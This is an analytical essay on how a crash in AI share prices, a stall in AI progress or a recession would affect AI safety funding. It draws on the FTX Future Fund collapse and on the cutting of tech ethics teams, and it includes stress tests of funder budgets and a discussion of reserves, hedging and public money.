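Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals and expected most of its members to do similar work elsewhere in the company. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years.

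Whether Microsoft cut ethics work more than other work depends on which staff are counted. Its ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other teams, leaving seven. Microsoft then closed the team entirely, while cutting about 5% of staff across the company. However, it reported in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. If the seven had worked on it full-time and Microsoft had hired nobody in between, it would have cut 5% of its full-time responsible-AI staff (7 out of 136), about the same share as in the rest of the company.

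Staff numbers may understate the loss. Members of the closed team had worked directly with product designers, and a central office that writes rules may not replace that contact. At Twitter, the ethical AI team clearly fared worse than the company as a whole. These teams mostly worked on problems such as bias and harm to users, so their closure is only indirect evidence about research on catastrophic risks.

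The timing also makes it hard to blame the downturn alone. Microsoft announced its layoffs in January 2023, the same month as a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. In October 2022, a Microsoft vice-president had told the ethics and society team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The company was cutting costs overall while spending more on AI, and the AI boom may have harmed the team more than the downturn did.

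In 2023, a company could move money from its other products to AI. If investors lost confidence in AI and AI shares fell, a company would have to cut capabilities work too, and safety teams might lose less relative to other teams. Safety teams could also lose more if managers kept only the staff who bring in revenue. The cuts of 2022 and 2023 can't show which is more likely.

### FTX and its Future Fund

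A downturn directly affected AI safety research in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In less than a year, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest donors to AI safety research. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to projects meant to improve the long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Its database lists about $32 million for AI safety between February and August, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. Some recipients may never have received the full amount listed.

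The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had hired people or turned down other work expecting this money. Unlike a company whose share price falls, they had no revenue to fall back on, and many had only one or two large donors.

Even grantees that had already received their money might have to return it, because FTX's creditors could ask a court to recover payments made before the bankruptcy. Payments from the last 90 days seemed most at risk, but in cases of fraud American bankruptcy law allows creditors to go back two years. The fund was only nine months old, so none of its grants was clearly safe. Grantees had to either leave the money unspent or use it for research knowing they might have to repay it.

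The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the career-advice service 80,000 Hours, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. A donor that collapses can therefore do more damage than one that stops giving, because grantees can lose money they have already received.

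Within days, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the field's largest remaining donor, invited affected grantees to apply for help. But it also paused most new commitments to long-term causes until January 2023 while it decided how much stricter to be. It had less money to give, because most of its funding came from shares in Meta, which lost about 64% of their value in 2022.

Funding for AI safety continued in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, nearly as much as the Future Fund had listed the year before. The same projects may not have survived, because new donors may have supported different ones. No one immediately replaced the much larger sums the Future Fund had hoped to give.

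FTX failed because of fraud, not because investors lost faith in AI. It had bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares, and the people handling its bankruptcy sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Rising AI valuations therefore helped repay FTX's creditors. A general fall in AI shares would instead reduce the wealth of several donors to AI safety at the same time.

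## What would an AI crash do to safety work?

A fall in AI shares would make many donors to AI safety poorer and leave the labs with less money. It could also slow the development of dangerous systems, make computing cheaper and free engineers for other jobs. Whether safety work gains or loses overall depends mostly on why the shares fell.

### Three kinds of crash

In a price crash, investors lose confidence in AI companies' profits while the models keep improving. This could happen if competition cuts the labs' margins or lenders stop financing data centres. In a stall, the models stop getting much better. One reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) describes how disappointing models could put investors off, leading labs to cut costs and the next models to disappoint too. In a recession, spending and share prices fall across the economy, including in AI.

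| | Price crash | Stall | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' wealth | Falls with AI shares | Falls with AI shares, probably for longer | Falls even for donors without AI shares |
| Lab budgets | Customers keep paying, investors stop | Revenue stops growing, investors stop | Customers and investors both cut back |
| Public money | Little direct change | Less urgency to spend on AI | Lower tax revenue, more competing needs |
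| Hiring | Lab pay falls because much of it is in shares | Labs lay off researchers | Layoffs nearly everywhere |
| Price of computing | Stays fairly high while customers use AI | Falls as labs train fewer models | Falls as customers use less |
| Political attention | Follows new abilities and incidents | Probably fades | Moves to jobs and banks |

TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just as the case for checking them became stronger. This is true of a price crash, because the risk would keep growing while funding did not. It is less true of a stall in AI progress, which would give safety researchers more time, although the models already in use would still need testing.

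Donors would find it hardest to protect themselves against a recession. The economist Gita Gopinath, cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash of 2000 could cost American households more than $20 trillion in wealth and foreign investors $15 trillion. She also thinks the United States is poorly placed to respond, partly because record government debt limits how much it could spend.

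### What the labs would cut

OpenAI depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. To operate on their revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by 52% and Anthropic by only 3%. Both have cash reserves that would delay the cuts, but Anthropic has made spending commitments on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing.

In a reply to Remmelt, Vladimir Nesov points out that AI companies can cut training and research at short notice, whereas data centres built to serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. Safety teams are funded from the research budget, so they would be exposed to cuts, as would the work that makes models more dangerous.

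The economist Gan's model of a lab's computing gives a rough idea of how a crash would affect the balance between capability and safety research. If a lab short of cash moves half of the computing it uses for each to paying customers, capability progress in the model slows to 71% of its previous speed. The growth of safety knowledge slows to 85%, because half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing. The lab would therefore learn about 20% more about safety for each step in capability.

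This result depends on managers cutting both kinds of research equally, and the closure of ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 is a reason to doubt they would. A lab desperate for revenue might also test its models less before releasing them, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

A crash would probably help safety researchers who need their own computing power. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips, the owner had to charge $3.94 per chip-hour to recover all its costs over six years. Once the owner has paid for the building and the chips, renting them out at any price above the running cost of about $0.57 per chip-hour is better than leaving them idle. In a severe glut, a research group with a fixed computing budget might therefore get up to seven times as much computing power.

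The benefit would not last as long as it did with optical fibre. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, writing about a possible glut, argues that three-year-old AI chips would not help newcomers challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware. Safety researchers have less need to match those companies, but they still need access to the newest models, which cheap chips don't provide. Cheap computing would also help capabilities research. Remmelt worries that researchers freed from pressure to release products would use the computing power to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

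### A stress test of safety giving

Most independent safety organisations depend on donors, whose yearly giving is the product of three numbers:

yearly safety giving = wealth × payout rate × share for safety

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. If that is 8% of the wealth behind it, the wealth is $25 billion, and its safety giving is $25 billion × 0.08 × 0.5 = $1 billion. The 8% comes from *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, where Berger and Favaloro (2022) calculated that spending 8% to 10% of remaining assets a year would do the most good in global health. The $25 billion is illustrative because the funder's actual assets are not public.

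Suppose half of this wealth is in AI shares, and those shares fall by 50%. The total drops by a quarter, to $18.75 billion. At the same payout rate and the same share for safety, safety giving also drops by a quarter, to $750 million. The starting wealth makes no difference to the percentage:

new giving = old giving × (1 − share of wealth in AI × fall in AI shares)

This makes it possible to test every funder without knowing how rich its donors are. The next table uses the amounts that Manifund expects for 2026 and makes these assumptions:

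- The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is all in OpenAI shares.
- Astralis, which takes no money from AI companies, has donors with 30% of their wealth in AI shares, mostly through ordinary index funds.
- All other donors have 50% of their wealth in AI shares, a category that includes large technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft.
- Other investments keep their value.
- Payout rates and the share for safety stay the same, budgets adjust at once and no new donors arrive.

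| Millions of dollars | Expected for 2026 | AI shares fall 50% | AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 750 | 600 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 85 | 76 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 48 | 38 |
| Seven smaller funders | 138 | 104 | 83 |
| Total | 1,852 | 1,337 | 1,027 |

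Giving falls by 28% in the milder case and 45% in the severe one. Some of the funders listed in separate rows also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons. His losses could therefore reduce a grantee's funding from all three at once.

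The 50% assumption matters more than any other, so the next table varies it for everyone except the OpenAI Foundation. The table also includes a recession scenario, which keeps the first table's assumptions except that other investments fall by 30%.

| Total safety giving, in billions of dollars | AI shares fall 50% | AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of wealth in AI shares | 1.57 | 1.40 |
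| 50% of wealth in AI shares | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 80% of wealth in AI shares | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Recession | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Budgets fixed in dollars | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Every total is above the $0.57 billion that the same funders gave in 2025, so on these assumptions a crash would undo much, but not all, of one year's growth in philanthropy. The cuts would still hurt organisations that had hired staff based on their 2026 budgets. The 2026 total also overstates the funding for that year's work, because some of the grants cover several years.

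### Budgets in dollars or percentages

The last row of the table assumes that funders keep their plans whatever happens to their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation could easily do this, because the $1 billion it has pledged for one year would be only 2.3% of its stake in OpenAI even if the stake lost 80% of its value. Donors who give away a tiny part of their fortune can keep to their plans in a crash, provided they can still sell some shares.

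A donor who already spends quickly is less able to keep giving the same amount after a crash. If Coefficient's donors had $25 billion earning 5% a year and always gave $2 billion a year, the money would last about 20 years. If AI shares fell 50%, it would last 13 years, and if they fell 80%, less than 10. Giving a fixed percentage of the remaining money each year would never use it up, but would pass the whole loss on to grantees.

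Many endowments set each year's budget as a percentage of their average wealth over the past several years. If wealth drops by 25% and stays there, a three-year average puts the budget 8% below its original level in the first year, 17% below in the second and 25% below in the third. Grantees still face the full cut, but they have two more years to prepare for it.

Coefficient's grants do not always rise and fall in proportion to its assets. By July 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy, its available assets had fallen by about 40% in half a year, and it cut its planned funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, from $500 million to $350 million. By the end of the year, its assets were down by about half. Yet Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023) reports that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022,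 up from about $400 million the year before. It had planned to roughly double its giving, so grants were about a fifth below plan. It later recovered half of the loss and gave more than $750 million in 2023.

The longer record is harder to interpret. NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted Moskovitz's wealth against the funder's yearly spending and saw little correlation. A commenter saw a fairly strong correlation in the same chart, with 2018 as the only clear exception. A few years of data can't settle this, particularly because the funder was young and its spending would have grown anyway.

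Some grants are also easier to cut than others. Berger and Favaloro explain this with two charities. A bednet charity does 1,100 units of good per dollar with its first $10 million and 1,000 with its next $10 million. A charity researching malaria treatments does 2,000 units per dollar with its first $10 million but only 500 with its next, because suitable researchers are scarce. If a funder becomes poorer and raises its minimum from 950 to 1,050 units per dollar, the bednet charity loses half its grant and the research charity loses nothing.

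Much AI safety research resembles the malaria research, so a funder following this logic would protect the best teams and cut the work that expands easily, such as large computing budgets. The funder applied this logic to the field in 2022, when it raised its standard for grants meant to protect the long-term future. It estimated that only about 55% of the money it had given to such work in the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. The collapse of FTX contributed to the change by leaving many more applicants competing for the same money.

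Donors' promises to other causes could deepen the next cut to AI safety funding. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. If the malaria money is spread evenly, $2.5 billion is already promised for 2027. Suppose the donors planned to give $4 billion that year, including $1 billion for AI safety, and a crash made them reduce the total to $3 billion. If they kept their promise to GiveWell, all other causes would share $500 million instead of $1.5 billion. If those causes were all cut by the same percentage, AI safety would get about $333 million, a 67% cut caused by a 25% fall in total giving.

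### Money that has not arrived

The largest losses would be to future donations. Nan Ransohoff estimates that there will be $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, almost all of it in OpenAI and Anthropic shares, so an 80% fall in their price would leave about $74 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that nonprofits are preparing to expand. Five percent of the company was worth about $88 billion at the close of its first day of trading, and would be worth less than $18 billion after an 80% fall.

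However, much of that money might have gone unused for years. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the money available for strict AI safety in 2028 is over seven times what the field can spend well. If a crash removed 80% of it, $1.37 billion would remain, still more than the $0.92 billion the field could spend well that year. The scenario has the field's capacity growing almost 50% a year, so after such a crash money would become the main limit from about 2029 instead of 2033. A near-term crash would therefore hurt the field's later growth more than its current work.

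That conclusion assumes that donors give what they can. Newly rich people who have just lost most of their wealth on paper may wait for prices to recover, and owners who can't yet sell may lose the chance altogether. The OpenAI Foundation's funding also depends on OpenAI's value. OpenAI says the foundation's model safety programme will support independent testing and new industry standards. If OpenAI's value collapsed, the evaluators who rely on this programme could lose money just when the company was under the most pressure to cut corners.

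### Would a crash discredit warnings about AI?

Since 2024, some people in AI safety have warned that a crash would reduce the field's credibility as well as its funding. The public might decide that those who called AI dangerous had fallen for the same bubble as investors, and politicians might lose interest for several years. Lower funding and hostile press coverage could then damage morale and lead to further setbacks. Those who raise this concern do not think the public would be right. A halving of AI shares might mean that very powerful AI arrives a couple of years later, which would hardly change how much protection is worthwhile.

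An AI crash would endanger safety work most if progress stalled, because many warnings depend on predictions of rapid progress. Someone who predicted that AI would transform the world by 2028 would look foolish if it did not, even if they were right about other things. Safety advocates can limit this risk by basing their arguments on what models have already done, such as the breach of Hugging Face, and by giving date ranges instead of single dates.

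Public concern about AI could outlast a price crash, because people can worry about deepfakes, surveillance or losing their jobs without believing that Nvidia is worth its share price. Remmelt lists artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and some Christian groups among those already angry about AI. One reader, who disagrees with him about the chance of a crash, adds that people would keep using AI even if several AI companies failed, so they would still encounter its problems.

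The events of 2022 and 2023 offer some support for this view. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, near the end of a year in which technology shares fell sharply. Within about a year, leading scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Britain had held an AI safety summit and the US president had issued an executive order on AI. Public interest seems to have followed the technology, but AI shares also rose in 2023, so the technology's influence is hard to separate from the market's.

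### Would weaker companies be easier to restrict?

*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024) presents a crash as an opportunity. Remmelt, who campaigns against the labs, argues that executives short of money would be too distracted to resist regulation, journalists would turn on them, and anger at the waste would replace optimism. He suggests using the moment to require approval before a company can sell a model, with independent auditors checking its safety tests. Another contributor to the discussion would use it to seek international treaties and controls on large models.

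Remmelt expects the field to waste the opportunity. Many of its leaders have taken positions inside companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful, and he thinks sceptics would ridicule that idea after a crash. He therefore wants donors to fund a separate movement that unites groups with different complaints about AI and is willing to use civil disobedience.

The main objection is that a crash may not weaken the companies. Google has large profits from other businesses, and Microsoft or Amazon could rescue the labs they have backed. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft might absorb its staff and models, and the researchers would continue their work elsewhere. A crash could then leave AI in the hands of a few companies with more lobbying power than the labs have now. Governments might also protect a struggling industry that they consider important to national security,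 which Remmelt lists among his own reasons to doubt a crash.

His argument works best if prices crash while incidents continue, because the labs would be short of money and the public would still see a danger. In a recession, legislators would have more urgent problems and might fear destroying jobs. In a stall, they would have less reason to act. All three cases favour groups that have already drafted laws and built alliances, because any chance to legislate could be brief.

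Remmelt's forecasts have done poorly so far. In August 2024 he gave at least an 80% chance that, within five years, AI investment and AI shares would both fall sharply for three months or more. He raised this to 90% in October, cut it to 40% by February 2025 after tech leaders gained influence over the US government, and was back up to 70% in March. In April 2025 he wrote that the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. Yet American AI companies raised about three times as much venture capital in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2024.

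*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and the trader Marcus Abramovitch. Remmelt would win $25,000 if at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business missed revenue targets by the end of 2026, and would otherwise pay $5,000. These odds are fair if the chance of a crash is one in six. Remmelt first put it at about one in four, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500, and later at one in eight, an expected loss of $1,250. By early 2026 both labs had already earned more than the targets for the whole bet, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

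The bet tested revenue, though Remmelt had said investment was more likely to fall than subscriptions. It is therefore evidence against a collapse in demand by 2026 but provides little evidence about share prices. His five-year forecast runs until August 2029 and could still come true. But repeated swings between 40% and 90% in seven months are a reason not to base a strategy on when a crash will happen. Preparing for a crash at an unknown time costs less and requires no forecast.

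### Could displaced engineers move into safety?

A crash could ease the shortage of people working on safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many employees of frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects. Leaving a lab during the boom means giving up a lot of pay, and a crash would reduce that loss. If OpenAI's stock fell by 80%, its average stock-based pay of $1.5 million would be worth $300,000.

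Lower pay could let the field grow while its income shrinks. Suppose safety organisations spend $800 million on 1,000 people, who each cost $600,000 in pay and $200,000 in other expenses. If a crash cuts their income by 28%, to $576 million, they can afford only 720 people at the same pay. If pay halves, they can afford 1,152. They can keep all 1,000 if pay falls by about 37%.

Pay for ordinary engineers is unlikely to halve. French workers who joined technology companies during the dot-com boom earned about 6% less than their peers by 2015. Employers would save the most on people with the rarest skills, whose pay had risen most. They also can't easily cut the salaries of existing staff, so they would save mostly on new hires.

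Not every laid-off engineer can do safety research. An engineer who has run large training jobs could build testing tools or secure a lab's systems almost immediately. But someone choosing research questions usually needs an experienced supervisor, and supervisors are already scarce. New organisations could relieve that shortage only if experienced people also left the labs to lead them.

Some programmes for people changing careers already exist. BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000, generally starting at $20,000, and decides in 12 days on average. Giving 1,000 engineers $50,000 each would cost $50 million, or about 4% of the money left after a 50% fall in the stress test. But funders can easily postpone such grants in a crisis. A funder that wants to hire displaced engineers would have to set the money aside before the crash, while labs are still outbidding everyone for the same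 people.

### Reserves and long grants

The simplest protection for a safety organisation is cash. A reserve of one year's spending covers the shortfall for about three and a half years if income falls by 28%, or just over two years if it falls by 45%. In either case, managers have time to find other donors or to shrink without abandoning projects halfway.

Long grants move the risk from the organisation to the funder. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. As FTX's grantees discovered, a long commitment protects a grantee only if the funder can still pay. Money the grantee has already received is therefore safer than promised instalments.

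Holding back money can delay safety work. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. If AI becomes dangerous within those two years, an organisation's unspent reserve will have protected its payroll without helping anyone else. A group that does urgent work with short contracts can reasonably keep a smaller reserve than one that has to maintain a large permanent staff.

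### Selling, hedging or holding AI shares

Donors can protect grantees by owning fewer AI shares. Moskovitz has gradually reduced his holding in Meta, which made Open Philanthropy less exposed to the company's share price. Selling is harder for the new donors, because OpenAI's shares have no public market and Anthropic's early owners usually have to wait some months after its listing to sell.

A donor who wants to keep listed shares can buy put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 and typically moves by 60% a year, and the interest rate is 4%. Under the standard pricing formula, the right to sell it for $70 in one year is worth about $7. The donor can then lose at most $37, including the cost of the option. Buying a new option each year for five years would cost about $35 if the share price stayed the same. The right to sell at $50 costs about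 $2 a year and would cover the most severe crashes.

The opposite strategy, mission hedging, means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. A donor who owns AI shares would have more money if AI advanced quickly and less if it stalled. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and $1 million given to safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow.

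| Investment | Money if progress is fast | Money if progress is slow | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $100 million | $100 million | 200 units |
| AI shares that rise with progress | $180 million | $20 million | 280 units |
| AI shares that fall despite progress | $20 million | $180 million | 120 units |

Each row averages $100 million. Mission hedging does 40% more good if share prices move with the danger and 40% less if they move against it. The strategy fails in a price crash, and AI shares can fall while models improve, as they did during the swings of November 2026. It also loses some of its advantage if the field can't use the extra money quickly during fast progress.

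Critics also object on ethical grounds to safety donors owning AI shares. They compare these donors to climate donors who own oil companies, and fear that they will oppose a pause in AI development because it would make them poorer. Holding the shares in a charitable fund prevents personal profit but leaves some conflict, since a donor may also want more to give away. Supporters answer that selling could mean missing very large gains in the scenario where safety money is most useful. The most defensible approach seems to be for donors to keep some AI shares for that scenario and hold enough safer assets to cover several years of promised grants.

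Coefficient limits the conflict in another way. When it and Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family foundation, invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they donate all the shares to a malaria charity by default, as Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) confirms. Manifund reports that Coefficient plans to put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027.

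This keeps its advice on AI policy separate from any profit from those companies. It does little to protect safety budgets from a crash, because it doesn't affect the shares that donors own elsewhere. It also moves the risk to a bednet charity, which can't know what the shares will be worth when it sells them.

### Public money and independent donors

Government grants do not depend directly on AI share prices, so they could steady safety funding when private donors cut back. They work best as commitments over several years. One-year awards, such as those from the American programme AI Forge, could come up for renewal during a recession, when it would be harder to get more money. Governments could also lose interest if AI progress stalled, as American funders eventually did with expert systems. Public money therefore protects safety work much better against a fall in share prices than against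 a recession or a stall in progress.

Astralis has gone furthest in avoiding the industry's money. It accepts no funding from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Well over a dozen donors in several countries contribute, and none dominates. This reduces the chance that one person's losses will close its programmes, and it leaves grantees freer to criticise the labs.

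A foundation that is independent of AI companies can still be exposed to AI shares through its donors. The 20 largest companies in the S&P 500 make up about half of its value, and many of them depend on AI, so even a retired doctor with an index fund is exposed. In the stress test, Astralis loses 24% when AI shares fall by 80%, compared with 40% for Coefficient. A foundation that wanted more protection would have to ask what its donors own as well as where they work. Astralis can maintain its rule against AI money partly because other funders do not follow it. If they all did, the field would lose much of its expected growth in giving, which comes from people who made their fortunes at the labs.
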